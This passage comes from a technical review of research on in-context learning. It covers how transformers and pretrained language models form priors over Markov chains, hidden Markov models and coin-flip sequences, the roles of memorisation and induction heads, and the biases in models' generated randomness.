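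This is impressive for a three-parameter formula, but some of the agreement comes from fitting. For example, wider networks memorised more, which the formula captures through a lower fitted β, so it describes the effect of width but does not predict it. The formula was also fitted only to forecasts on sequences from the training tasks.

Wurgaft et al. disagree with Raventós et al. on two points. Raventós et al. claimed that, with enough training tasks, longer training only brings a network closer to the generalising predictor, but Wurgaft et al. found that such networks still drift slowly towards memorisation. The second disagreement is mostly about which prior to use as the standard. Raventós et al. called the generalising solution non-Bayesian because it is not optimal for the training tasks. Wurgaft et al. reply that it is optimal for the distribution those tasks were drawn from, and that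 a preference for simple predictors can make it a rational choice.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a different reason why generalisation comes before memorisation. It argues that training moves toward the memorising solution from the start, and that the generalising solution resembles a rough version of it. That rough version reflects only simple statistics of the training tasks, such as their mean and spread, which are nearly the same for a large set of tasks as for the distribution they were drawn from. Early generalisation would then be a form of underfitting.

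Gibson and colleagues' circuits don't fit this picture perfectly, because retrieval and inference used different attention patterns in the second layer. But a simplified version of the retrieval circuit could also learn inference, given enough chains and a large enough task vector, so the two circuits may be less distinct than they look.

### Both strategies in one network

The chains in these experiments were all fairly common in training. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) used a very uneven mixture, in which three "major" chains produced 90 percent of the training sequences and a varying number of "minor" chains shared the other 10 percent. With enough minor chains, a single network used retrieval for the major chains and inference for new ones.

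The two strategies used nearly separate parts of the network's internal representation. Suppressing the directions that identify the major chains removed all of the network's gain from context on those chains, but only 13 percent of its gain on new chains. Suppressing a different set of directions removed almost all of the gain on new chains, but only 2 percent of the gain on the major ones. This is good evidence that the network had both strategies at once, and that an average of their forecasts would have described neither strategy well.

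A prior can therefore be concentrated on a few common processes and still give some probability to many others. A network with such a prior would forecast confidently from very little evidence when a prompt resembles a common process, but would need more evidence to estimate the probabilities when the prompt is unfamiliar.

Yan and colleagues argue that the change from retrieval to inference depends on the amount of data per minor chain. Making the network wider or training it for longer only delayed the change, but when they added chains while keeping the data per chain fixed, it did not occur in the range they could test. Their explanation seems to conflict with the storage limit Gibson and colleagues propose, but the two may apply at different scales. A network cannot memorise a chain from very little data, and even with plenty of data it may lack the capacity to store more than several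 thousand chains.

The same pattern held for Markov chains up to order 10, but Yan and colleagues also found a process for which the task-vector description fails. Each sequence contained a hidden string of 20 balanced brackets, scattered among random digits. Each of the 16,796 possible strings counts as a separate task. No fixed number of recent symbols is enough to predict the next bracket, because a closing bracket may match an opening bracket much earlier in the sequence.

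The network reached nearly the lowest possible loss on this process, but its internal state was not just a summary of the task plus the last few symbols. Even the number of brackets still open left 58 to 84 percent of the variation in that state unexplained, while the full history of brackets left only about 3 percent, so the network had apparently kept the history itself. A network can therefore predict well without a compact representation of the process, and a method that looks for task vectors could miss what such a network has learned.

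### A fair coin and a prior with two chains

The two-chain training set from the start of this section shows how badly a narrow mixture can distort forecasts. Suppose a forecaster knows only the chain that repeats with probability 0.9 and the chain that repeats with probability 0.1, with equal prior weights, and observes a fair coin. Each repeat multiplies the odds in favour of the repeating chain by 9, and each switch divides them by 9. After r repeats and s switches, the odds are 9^(r−s), and only the difference matters:

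| Repeats minus switches | Weight of the repeating chain | Forecast of a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

With a fair coin, the difference between the number of repeats and the number of switches is a random walk that keeps returning to zero. After 100 opportunities to repeat or switch, the difference is zero in 8 percent of sequences. In the other 92 percent, the forecast of a repeat is at least 0.89 or at most 0.11. Forecasts near 0.5 become rarer with more data, and the forecaster never settles on 0.5. When the forecast is close to 0.9 or 0.1, the expected loss is about 1.74 bits per flip, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows that the coin is fair.

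The forecaster sometimes shows persistence bias and sometimes alternation bias, depending on which kind of outcome has been more common so far. Averaged over many sequences, its forecast of a repeat is exactly 0.5, so the average alone would not reveal either bias.

If the true process repeats slightly more often than it switches, the forecaster settles on the wrong answer. With a true repeat probability of 0.55, the lead of repeats over switches grows by about one every ten flips. The forecast eventually stays close to 0.9 because the repeating chain fits the flips better than the alternative, though neither fits well.

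Trained networks can have the same problem. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on 64 symbols that each stood for a pair of values, with each value following its own eight-state chain. For the test, they randomly reassigned the symbols to pairs and kept the new assignment throughout the sequence. The values that the network had learned to associate with the symbols no longer followed independent chains. After 1,024 symbols, one transformer's loss was still 2.31 bits per symbol higher than that of a forecaster that knew the source. The excess was 2.30 bits for the exact Bayesian forecaster with the same training prior, and the theoretical limit is 2.24 bits however long the sequence. Feder and Urbanke did not try their two-coin network on a fair coin, which would have been the closest test of the example here.

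A small prior weight on the right process is enough for the forecaster to identify it. Suppose the forecaster gives the fair coin a weight of 0.01 and splits the rest between the two chains. After 11 repeats and 9 switches, the fair coin's weight is 0.98 and the forecast of a repeat is 0.51. If the fair coin never occurs, including it adds at most 0.015 bits to the total loss, however long the sequence is. When Feder and Urbanke trained networks on an equal mixture of three families of processes, not knowing which family applied added at most 1.58 bits to the ideal forecaster's total loss. Leaving out the right process, however, can add to the loss on every symbol.

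Adding a large range of processes to a mixture slows learning from a sequence more than adding a single process does. A forecaster that allows any ten-state chain needs hundreds of symbols to learn which one it is seeing, while one that chooses from a short list needs only a dozen. *The Illusion of Replacement* cites a proof that training on a broader choice of tasks makes a network more robust to new conditions but less efficient with the data in its prompt.

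### From artificial mixtures to natural text

Nobody can calculate the ideal forecast for natural text, because its mixture is unknown, but Feder and Urbanke think mismatched expectations will keep making language models' predictions worse on unusual text, however long the prompt. They also expect the comparison with an ideal forecaster to fail when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources. The choice of training tasks has received little study, according to *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), although in-context learning cannot work if test tasks are totally unrelated to training tasks.

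We can infer little about language models from the thresholds of 64, 94 and 7,000 chains, because the thresholds depend on the width of the network and the number of states, among other things. It is hard to predict even whether retrieval or inference would dominate in language models. Large models have more room to memorise, which favours retrieval. But text contains a huge variety of processes, many of them rare, and Yan and colleagues' results suggest that rare processes favour inference.

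The experiment that mixes major and minor chains is probably the closest of these to natural text, which has a few very common patterns and many rare ones. Yan and colleagues looked for a similar division in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using simple word tasks such as translation and finding antonyms. As examples accumulated, the models' internal states moved towards the directions for familiar tasks, but for unnatural versions of the tasks they stayed mostly outside those directions. Gemma-3-4B was a partial exception.

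They also gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct statements by one of three personas. Its internal weight on the correct persona rose from one third to 0.95 over 128 statements. The evidence from pretrained models is observational, and neither test used sequences with repeats or switches.

Natural text is also bursty: a name or technical term that has just appeared is likely to appear again soon. A model trained on it could learn to assign recent symbols a higher probability, and might do the same when predicting coin flips. Chan and colleagues' results make it plausible that burstiness leads a model to use its context, but they do not show that burstiness produces persistence bias.

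A corpus as broad as the internet almost certainly includes some sequences that are close to fair coin flips. An ideal forecaster that gave this process even a tiny prior weight would soon favour it when predicting fair flips. With a prior weight of one in a billion on the fair coin, the two-chain forecaster would typically need only 50 to 60 flips. So if a language model's forecasts stay far from one half after hundreds of fair flips, a low prior weight is unlikely to be the reason. More likely, the model never learned to treat the flips in such sequences as independent, because a process that rare contributes almost nothing to the training loss.

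## What text-trained models expect of unfamiliar Markov sequences

Researchers can generate a string of letters or digits from a Markov chain and put it in a language model's prompt without explanation. Because they know the chain's true probabilities, they can measure how far off the model's forecasts are, even though they don't know the mixture behind its training text. Such experiments show fairly directly what a model can infer from a prompt. It is harder to tell what the model expected beforehand, or whether that expectation came from the training text or the architecture.

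### Reading transition probabilities from a model's output

Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind on Meta's Llama 2 in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*. They drew random transition matrices for four-state Markov chains, wrote each state as a digit, and gave the model the resulting series with no instructions. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary at each position. Liu and colleagues kept only the scores of the digits that stood for states and converted them into probabilities that sum to one. These probabilities are the model's estimate of the current state's row in the transition matrix.

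They compared this estimate q with the true row p using the Bhattacharyya distance,

$$D(p,q) = -\ln \sum_j \sqrt{p_j q_j},$$

which is zero when the two are identical. For example, a forecast of 0.5 and 0.5 is at a distance of 0.05 from a true row of 0.8 and 0.2. Over ten random chains, the distance fell rapidly as the prompt got longer, on a curve similar to that of the bigram estimate. The chains were new and random, so memorised text could not have supplied their transition probabilities.

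The method's error almost stopped falling for chains with nine or more states, even in a model with 70 billion parameters. Lack of data probably doesn't explain this, since a series of 1,000 symbols visits each of nine states about 111 times on average. The error also stopped falling after about 100 steps for Brownian motion, a process whose values drift without limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its lack of a stable long-run distribution.

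Discarding the scores of tokens that aren't states of the chain lets us compare the forecast with the true row of the transition matrix, but it also removes part of the model's prior. After the first few digits, a model might reasonably assign probability to a comma, a line break or a digit that the chain never produces. The rescaled forecast shows only how the model divides the remaining probability among the permitted states.

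Liu and colleagues tested only models trained on text, so their experiment does not separate the effect of that training from the effect of the architecture. A different training set might have given the same curves. Edelman and colleagues' small transformers learned to estimate transition probabilities from the prompt after training only on Markov chains, so the ability does not require training on text.

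### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model is a harder test because the forecaster doesn't see the states. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, tested open-weight Qwen and Llama models on 234 hidden Markov model settings, with 2 to 64 hidden states and 2 to 64 symbols. For each setting, they generated 4,096 sequences of 2,048 symbols, usually written as letters, and evaluated the forecasts after 4, 8, 16 and so on up to 2,048 observations.

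They also varied two properties that affect how hard a process is to predict. One is *entropy*, the amount of randomness in the hidden transitions and in the symbols each state emits. The other is how fast the hidden chain *mixes*, meaning how fast the influence of its earlier states fades. They measured mixing by λ₂, the second-largest eigenvalue of the hidden transition matrix. The influence of a state d steps ago shrinks roughly as λ₂^d, so after ten steps about 0.1 percent of it is left at λ₂ = 0.5 and about 90 percent at λ₂ = 0.99.

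The language models' accuracy usually rose with context length and then levelled off. When entropy was low and mixing was fast, it reliably came close to that of the Viterbi algorithm, which is given the true probabilities. Dai and colleagues counted a model as converged when its accuracy was within 0.025 of Viterbi's and at least 95 percent as high. Slower mixing delayed convergence, and when entropy was near its maximum, accuracy was still below Viterbi's after 2,048 symbols. The number of states did not affect the speed of convergence when entropy was the same share of its maximum.

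The best forecast averages over the hidden states, whereas Viterbi finds the most likely sequence of hidden states and forecasts from the last one. Dai and colleagues are therefore not quite right to call Viterbi's accuracy the theoretical optimum. With the two occasionally swapped coins from the first section, the most likely sequence after HHHHT ends with the heads-heavy coin, so Viterbi gives heads a probability of 0.86. Averaging over both coins with the belief state gives 0.61. Both methods predict heads, so they have the same accuracy here, but Viterbi's forecast is much more confident.

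The comparison with methods that had to learn the process from the same sequence is more impressive. In an example with eight hidden states and eight symbols, Qwen2.5-7B did better than all of them:

- **N-gram estimates.** The bigram estimate was the best of these.
- **Baum–Welch.** This standard algorithm for fitting hidden Markov models received the correct number of states, but it converged slowly and often unreliably.
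- **Spectral learning.** This method, which works from the frequencies of short symbol combinations, did reach the optimum, but was unstable in short contexts.
- **Newly trained networks.** A recurrent network and a two-layer transformer, both trained from scratch, gave unstable results.

Dai and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may resemble spectral learning, partly because both take longer when mixing is slow. Their bound on the data that spectral learning needs is proportional to 1/(1 − λ₂), so raising λ₂ from 0.5 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 50 if nothing else changes. But slow mixing makes the task harder for almost any method, so this similarity is weak evidence about what the language models compute.

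Fast mixing also makes the hidden states less important. Dai and colleagues found that when mixing is fast, a forecaster that knows the true probabilities but sees only the last symbol does almost as well as Viterbi. A model could therefore converge in many of the easy settings without tracking hidden states. The belief states that Balcells and colleagues found inside language models are better evidence that models track them.

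The same approach worked on one real dataset but not on another. A language model given more than 1,000 earlier trials predicted 86.2 percent of seven mice's choices between left and right, while a model that neuroscientists had built for the task predicted 82.2 percent. For rats whose reward probabilities kept drifting, a longer context barely helped the language model, and a specialised model did much better.

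The small transformer differed from Qwen in size and depth, and it learned by changing its weights on the test sequence, so it is not a proper control for architecture. Its poor results show that a transformer with no earlier training learns badly from one short sequence, but not that the earlier training has to be on text.

### Why the prior shows early

Suppose two forecasters observe a binary chain that repeats its last symbol 70 percent of the time. One starts as if it had already seen eight repeats and two switches, and the other as if it had seen two repeats and eight switches. If exactly 70 percent of the observed transitions are repeats, they give the next repeat these probabilities:

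| Transitions observed | Forecaster expecting repeats | Forecaster expecting switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The two forecasters start with opposite priors but are practically indistinguishable after 2,000 transitions. They can't be distinguished by accuracy after only about 15, because both then give a repeat a higher probability than a switch and so make the same predictions. But their probabilities still differ by 0.20 after 20 transitions.

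The speed of convergence is not much more informative. If an estimate adds a fixed number to each count, the distance that Liu and colleagues used eventually halves when the data doubles, whatever that number is. Convergence rules out some priors, such as one that gives the true process no weight, but it leaves a very wide range.

Dai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B the same kinds of processes written as letters, digits or punctuation marks. In long contexts, accuracy was similar for all three. In short contexts, however, the model did much worse on letters when the hidden transitions had low entropy. Such processes are more likely to produce runs like AAAAA. Dai and colleagues suggest that developers often filter repeated strings out of training text, so the model may have seen few of them.

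This is the clearest case so far of an effect of training data. An untrained transformer does not systematically treat the letter A differently from the digit 1, so a consistent difference between them must come from training. The proposed cause is less certain. Dai and colleagues cite OLMo-2's developers, not Qwen's, for the filtering, and such a filter would presumably remove runs of digits too. If they are right, filtering would teach a model to expect too few long runs, which is an alternation bias. The burstiness of natural text would have the opposite effect.

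Language models also expect some symbols more than others. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measures how strongly the general frequency of tokens in text influences a model's predictions. In pretrained Llama models tested on 200 Wikipedia passages, this influence declined as coherent context accumulated, and it tended to be weaker in larger models. The decline depended on how much the context explained, not simply on its length. General token frequencies could therefore matter for longer in a meaningless string of letters than in an article, though the Wikipedia test does not cover that case. These frequencies provide a prior over which symbols are common, but not over whether symbols repeat or alternate.

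### After a word appears for the second time

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave language models 500 common English words in random order, followed by a repeat of the word from the middle of the list. That word had occurred only once before, so the long prompt contained only one example of what follows it. The researchers averaged the next-word probabilities over 5,000 random orders to remove the effect of meaning, since "sky" is likely to follow "blue" wherever the two words appear in the list.

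The right forecast depends almost entirely on the prior. Someone who thinks the list is starting again from the middle should be nearly certain that the same word will come next as the first time. For someone who assumes an order-1 Markov chain over the 500 words, with a uniform prior over each row of transition probabilities, the add-one rule gives that word a probability of 2/501, or 0.4 percent, twice that of any other word.

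Bajaj and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each in its *base* version, which has only been through pretraining, and in a version further trained to follow instructions. They then disabled the 100 attention heads that behaved most like induction heads or, as a control, 100 random heads that were not among the 300 most induction-like. The table gives the average probability of the word that had followed the first occurrence:

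| Model | Before removal | Without 100 induction heads | Without 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.17% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 4.37% | 1.42% | 6.87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.54% | 0.02% | 0.59% |
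| Gemma-2-9B, base | 7.13% | 0.21% | 0.48% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.50% | 0.16% | 1.44% |

(For the instruction-tuned models, the first column comes from a run with one random head disabled, which should make little difference.)

The word that had followed the current word earlier was the most likely word from the list in five of the eight models: both versions of Qwen and Gemma, and the instruction-tuned Mistral. Llama showed only a slight preference for it, and the base Mistral gave more probability to repeating the current word. Even where the preference was clear, the probability was usually small. Base Qwen gave its most likely listed word less than 0.2 percent, the share each word would get from an even split over the list, because most of its probability went to words outside the list.

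Base Gemma's 7 percent is far above the add-one rule's 0.4 percent. An add-α rule would need an α of about 0.03 to match it. That α corresponds to a prior in which each word has only a few likely successors, which is a sensible expectation for text.

Removing induction heads sharply reduced the preference in all five models that had it, while removing random heads usually strengthened it. Base Gemma was an exception, as removing random heads also cut its figure from 7.13 to 0.48 percent. The contrast is clearer with 30 heads removed, which left 0.2 percent when they were induction heads and 2.2 percent when they were random. Removing induction heads also made base Llama and base Mistral more likely to repeat the current word.

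Induction heads are not enough to produce the preference. Mistral's base version had the highest average induction score of the eight models but still favoured repeating the current word. Llama can recall a list in order despite its weak response. When Bajaj and colleagues prompted the instruction-tuned Llama with several 14-letter lists, each followed by an exact copy, it continued a new list in the right order 98 percent of the time. That fell to 28 percent without 50 of its induction heads, compared with 90 percent without 50 random heads. Llama used these heads when the examples showed that the task was to copy, but they had little effect on its forecast for a single list.

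These removals identify a mechanism but do not explain why it developed. The four model families differ in both architecture and training data, so comparing them does not separate the effects of the two. The two versions of Mistral share an architecture, so the change from repeating a word to recalling the word that followed it comes from later training rather than pretraining.

### Why long contexts might lead to repetition

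When a language model generates a long text, it sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase. Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, argue that this can follow from the way attention averages over its context. If the tokens come from a steady source, the weighted average that a head computes settles down as the context grows, much as the average of many dice rolls does. Under certain conditions, they prove, the output approaches

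$$\gamma\,\Theta_V\,\Sigma\,\Theta_K^{\top}\,\Theta_Q\,x_t,$$

where x_t is the vector for the current token, the Θs are the head's weights and γ is a positive number. Σ is the covariance matrix of the input vectors, which records how their components vary together. The earlier tokens now matter only through Σ, and it no longer makes a difference which of them occurred where. The average squared error is at most proportional to 1/n for a context of n tokens, so the bound on the typical error halves when the context becomes four times as long.

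If this happens in every layer, the network's final output depends only on the current token. Generation then approaches an order-1 Markov chain, however many layers the network has. Such a chain can easily get caught in a loop. Suppose the most likely word after "the" is "end", after "end" is "of", and after "of" is "the". A model that always chose the most likely next word would write "the end of the end of" forever. Random sampling would eventually break the loop, but if each of the three steps has a probability of 0.98, the chance of completing another round is still 94 percent.

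The proof assumes that the source is stationary and that dependence between tokens fades with distance. It also assumes that attention scores stay moderate and that the vectors in each layer have an elliptical distribution, which is a stretched version of one that is the same in every direction. Xu and Fang acknowledge that real prompts may not be stationary and that the elliptical shape is a modelling choice.

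A more serious problem is that their model's attention scores depend on the tokens' vectors and not on their positions. The first layer of a statistical induction head attends to the previous position, so it does not average over more tokens as the context grows. Rajaraman and colleagues' small transformers learned chains of order 8, so transformers don't have to collapse to order 1.

The loops also violate the proof's assumptions that the vectors vary in every direction and that the influence of the past fades over time. The vectors in a loop of three words vary in at most two directions, and the position in the cycle always depends on where the loop started. The theory can therefore describe how generation might drift towards a loop, but not what happens once it is in one.

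Xu and Fang tested the mathematics on simulated vectors, using random or hand-set weights, and did not test a trained language model. Their explanation is mainly architectural, because the averaging happens whatever the training data were, although the weights determine which loops are possible. A simpler explanation relies on the prior. Once a phrase has occurred several times in a row, a forecaster that considers repeating patterns plausible should expect it again, and induction heads can continue it. The two explanations make different predictions for long contexts without repetition, where only Xu and Fang's gives a reason for loops to start.

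### From text to numerical time series

Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) compare the effects of training and architecture more directly in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*. They further trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to forecast numerical time series, with each value rounded to one of 1,024 levels. They also trained a network with the same architecture on this task, starting from random weights.

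The text-trained network learned much faster than the randomly initialised one. After 128 training steps, its one-step forecast error, measured over the whole forecast distribution, was 49.5, compared with 151.8 for the randomly initialised network. The randomly initialised network needed about 6.8 times as many steps to reach the same error. By 4,096 steps the two had similar errors, so pretraining on text sped up learning but did not clearly improve the final forecasts.

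Without the further training, the text model forecast very poorly. Given the series as text, it had an error of 213.5, compared with 11.9 for a classical statistical method. Pretraining on text mostly gave the model an advantage in further training, which is different from an implicit prior.

Roger and colleagues also looked for traces of time series inside the original text model. They ran 1,920 Wikipedia passages through it and fitted one linear map that turned its internal state at each token into a number, so that each passage produced a curve. The fitting pushed each curve towards the most similar of 10,000 real time series and rewarded variety. They then varied the weights and the input:

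- With pretrained weights and real text, the curves matched 686 different series.
- With random weights and real text, they matched 54.
- With pretrained weights and random tokens, they matched 4.

The figure for random weights is doubtful, because the paper elsewhere uses the 200 best distinct matches for that condition. The direction of the result still seems right, because among the best 54 matches in each condition, the average squared error was 0.35 with pretrained weights and 0.72 with random ones. Overall, the matches were only moderately close. On new passages the average squared error was 0.72, which for standardised curves means a correlation of 0.64 with the best of 10,000 candidates.

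The collapse with random tokens suggests that much of the variety came from the passages. A pretrained network apparently tracks changes in a text that resemble the trends and jumps in numerical data. For example, Roger and colleagues found a feature that responded both to sudden changes of level in a time series and to passages full of measurements. But the network did not produce such patterns when its input had none, so the experiment is weak evidence that it expects them in an arbitrary sequence.

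Because the architecture was the same in both conditions, the faster learning must come from the pretrained weights. It could partly reflect their overall size and spread, which also differ from those of random weights. Roger and colleagues say they did not fully separate this effect from what the network had learned. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer could test this. Earlier researchers disagree about whether pretraining on text helps at all. Some attribute the gains to the architecture or to how numbers are encoded, while others find large benefits when there is little data or the test data differ from the training data.

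The comparison also doesn't show that text is special, since training on other structured data might give the same head start. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model that could help test this. It was trained only on sequences from randomly generated artificial languages, with a new language for each sequence, so the researchers know the distribution that its prior should reflect. If they trained the same architecture on text and gave both models the same short Markov sequences, any consistent difference in the first forecasts would come from the training data.

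## Random binary sequences that models generate

Coin flips are a simpler test than the letter sequences in the previous section. But people have strong ideas about what random flips look like, and language models may have learned those ideas from text. Researchers have given models three tasks. In a generation task, the model writes its own random sequence. In a judgment task, it judges whether a random process produced a given sequence. In a forecasting task, it is given flips from an outside source, such as a real coin, and assigns probabilities to the outcomes of the next flip.

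Only forecasting directly measures a prior over the outside process. A request like "Flip 20 fair coins" already names the process, so a model that followed it literally would give heads a probability of 0.5 every time, whatever its prior. If the output alternates too much, the model may have failed to apply the instruction, or it may have produced the kind of text that usually follows such a request. Judgments of randomness are also hard to interpret because they depend on what "random" means in the training text. The sequences generated by the small transformers in the first section did reveal their prior, but those models had no instructions to interpret.

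Generated sequences also depend on the *temperature*, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before the software draws a symbol. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). If a model gives a switch a probability of 0.6, its output will switch 60 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 69 percent at 0.5 and always at 0. Perfect alternation at temperature 0 therefore shows only that the model gave each switch a higher probability than a repeat, even if the difference was slight.

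### GPT-3.5 and the window-average model

In 2023, Bigelow and colleagues asked several OpenAI models for 1,000 flips of a weighted coin. They supplied "Heads" as the first flip to establish the format, set the temperature to 1, and kept 50 flips from each answer. They collected 200 sequences for each of 13 stated probabilities of tails, from 5 to 95 percent. Their main model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that was no longer available by January 2024.

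The share of tails in GPT-3.5's sequences roughly followed the stated probability, but it varied less from one sequence to the next than it would with a real coin. The longest runs were also too short, at every stated probability. Both errors resemble the gambler's fallacy. Bigelow and colleagues compared the output with a *window-average model*, which tries to keep recent flips in balance. If p is the stated probability of tails and m is the share of tails in the last w flips, the model gives tails a probability of

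$$\max(0,\ \min(1,\ 2p - m)).$$

With a window of w = 5, the model of a fair coin lowers the probability of another tails to 0.4 after three tails in the last five flips, and to zero after five. It switches between heads and tails 56 percent of the time on average and never produces a run longer than five. A real fair coin produces a run of six or more in 54 percent of 50-flip sequences.

The window-average model matched GPT-3.5's output better than independent flips did, but not completely. GPT-3.5 repeated some stretches of 20 flips more often than the model predicts, which suggests it had memorised some of them. However, it produced thousands of different stretches, most of them rarely, so it was probably not copying most of its output from training text.

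GPT-3.5 mostly alternated heads and tails (HTHTHT...) when the stated probability was exactly 50 percent, but not when it was 49 or 51 percent. Going from 49 to 50 percent changes the expected number of tails in 50 flips by only 0.5, so GPT-3.5 was almost certainly reacting to the wording rather than to the difference in probability. The window-average model cannot explain the alternation, because its output for a fair coin is irregular.

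Other models behaved differently. GPT-4 followed the stated probabilities closely and tended less to avoid long runs. A chat version of GPT-3.5 showed no clear gambler's fallacy, and when tails was more likely, most of its sequences ended up repeating "Tails". Two older models, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, were heavily biased and did not respond reliably to the stated probability.

### Judging whether a sequence is random

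A fair coin produces TTHTHHTH and HTTTTTTT with the same probability, 1 in 256, but the first looks more random to most people. *Subjective randomness* is how random a sequence seems, as opposed to how random the process behind it is. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes several models of it. One, based on work by Ruma Falk and Clifford Konold, measures how hard a sequence is to describe. It divides the sequence into runs, which count 1 each, and strictly alternating stretches, which count 2 each. TTHTHHTH splits into TT, HTH and HTH, for a total of 5, while HTTTTTTT splits into H and TTTTTTT, for a total of 2.

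HTHTHTHT also scores 2, so perfect alternation does not seem random by this measure. People tend to judge sequences that switch somewhat more often than chance as more random than truly random ones. But when GPT-3.5 was asked for flips of a fair coin, its sequence switched much more often than that, and a person trying to look random would probably avoid it.

Another definition compares two explanations of a sequence x of n flips:

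$$\text{randomness}(x) = \log_2 P(x \mid \text{random}) - \log_2 P(x \mid \text{non-random}) = K(x) - n.$$

The random explanation gives every sequence of n flips probability 2^(−n). The non-random one gives a sequence x probability 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. Suppose a program that repeats HTT takes 20 bits, ignoring the few extra bits needed to specify where to stop. Ten flips of the pattern favour the random explanation by 10 bits, while 30 flips favour the non-random one by 10 bits.

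Bigelow and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 increasingly long sequences made from nine repeating patterns and asked whether the process generating them was random. The model was nearly certain that it was when the sequences were short, but beyond some length, which differed between patterns, it quickly became nearly certain that it was not. With flips from a simulated fair coin, its average probability for "random" stayed at about 0.6 in long sequences, so length alone did not cause the switch. An ideal judge should become more confident that a sequence without a pattern is random as it gets longer, but GPT-3.5 did not.

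The smallest model, text-ada-001, also changed its answer, but it did so after about 50 flips for nearly every pattern, which looks more like a reaction to the sequence's length than an inference about the pattern. A sudden change of answer is therefore weak evidence that a model is reasoning about the process unless there is a control like the simulated coin.

### Sudden switches and Bayesian averaging

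A similar switch occurred in generation. Bigelow and colleagues gave a later version of GPT-3.5 a repeating pattern such as HTT and calculated the probability that its next six flips would continue the pattern, starting from any point in it. Only 3 of the 64 possible continuations do this, so random flips would continue the pattern about 5 percent of the time. The model's probability stayed low at first, then rose sharply towards 1. This happened even when the prompt described a weighted coin, so the description did not by itself determine what the model generated.

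They took the sudden rise as a sign of selecting the most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them. But averaging can also produce a sudden rise if the pattern starts with a low prior weight. Suppose a forecaster gives one specific pattern a prior weight of about one in a million and the rest to a fair coin. Each flip that fits the pattern doubles the odds in its favour, so the odds become even after 20 flips:

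| Flips that fit the pattern | Posterior weight of the pattern | Forecast with averaging | Forecast with selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 19 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 21 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The forecasts are for the symbol that would continue the pattern. With averaging, the pattern's weight rises from 10 to 90 percent in just over six flips. On a graph covering 100 flips, the rise would look like a sudden switch after a long plateau. The averaging curve in Bigelow and colleagues' illustration looked gradual because they gave the pattern a prior weight of one quarter, so there was no plateau before the rise.

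The switch therefore does not rule out averaging, but its width helps distinguish averaging from selection. Bigelow and colleagues also describe an intermediate rule that raises each posterior weight to a power τ and rescales the weights to sum to one. A τ of 1 gives averaging, and a very large τ gives selection. In the example, the rise takes about 6.3/τ flips, so a rise over only two flips would suggest a τ of about 3. Bigelow and colleagues introduced this rule because they observed smooth curves, which already count against pure selection. Estimating τ from a model's forecasts would also require checking the assumption that the model's alternative to the pattern is a fair coin.

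The repetition may have made GPT-3.5 lose track of the original request. To test this, Bigelow and colleagues added long alternating sequences of flips after ten multiple-choice exam questions. On most of the questions, the model still had a substantial probability of returning to the answer after hundreds of tokens, so it did not always just continue a repeating pattern. But the test does not fully exclude this explanation, because flips are irrelevant to an exam question but naturally follow a request for flips.

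### Coin flips from later models

Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked six models for sequences of 20 coin flips and compared the results with earlier data from people. Most models switched between heads and tails about five times in every eight flips, even at high temperatures, while a fair coin averages 3.5 switches. These models therefore switched about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for people. More than 94 percent of the models' sequences began with heads, compared with about 80 percent of people's.

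The first flip depended heavily on the prompt's wording in some models. At a temperature of 1.5, Qwen 2 started with heads 47 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned heads first and 91 percent when it mentioned tails first. People, by contrast, start with heads more often when they read "heads" first.

The output format even reversed Llama 3's bias. The model switched 65 percent of the time when it put spaces between the flips, which is alternation bias, but only 38 percent of the time when it left the spaces out, which is persistence bias. A prior over coin flips should not depend on spacing, so we can't infer Llama 3's prior from either figure alone.

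In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) asked 25 open-weight models, in 237 configurations, for 500 random symbols from pairs such as 0 and 1 or "car" and "sun", and examined the probabilities of the two symbols at each step. For most pairs, these probabilities were within a factor of two of each other in fewer than a quarter of steps. A generator that switched symbols with probability 0.6 would stay within that factor at every step, because 0.6 is only 1.5 times 0.4. The models' probabilities at individual steps were therefore much more uneven than a mild tendency to alternate would produce.

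Sequences of 0s and 1s passed 74 percent of standard randomness tests on average, compared with 46 percent for the other pairs. Richardeau and colleagues suggest this is because models have seen many binary strings in training, but they did not test this explanation.

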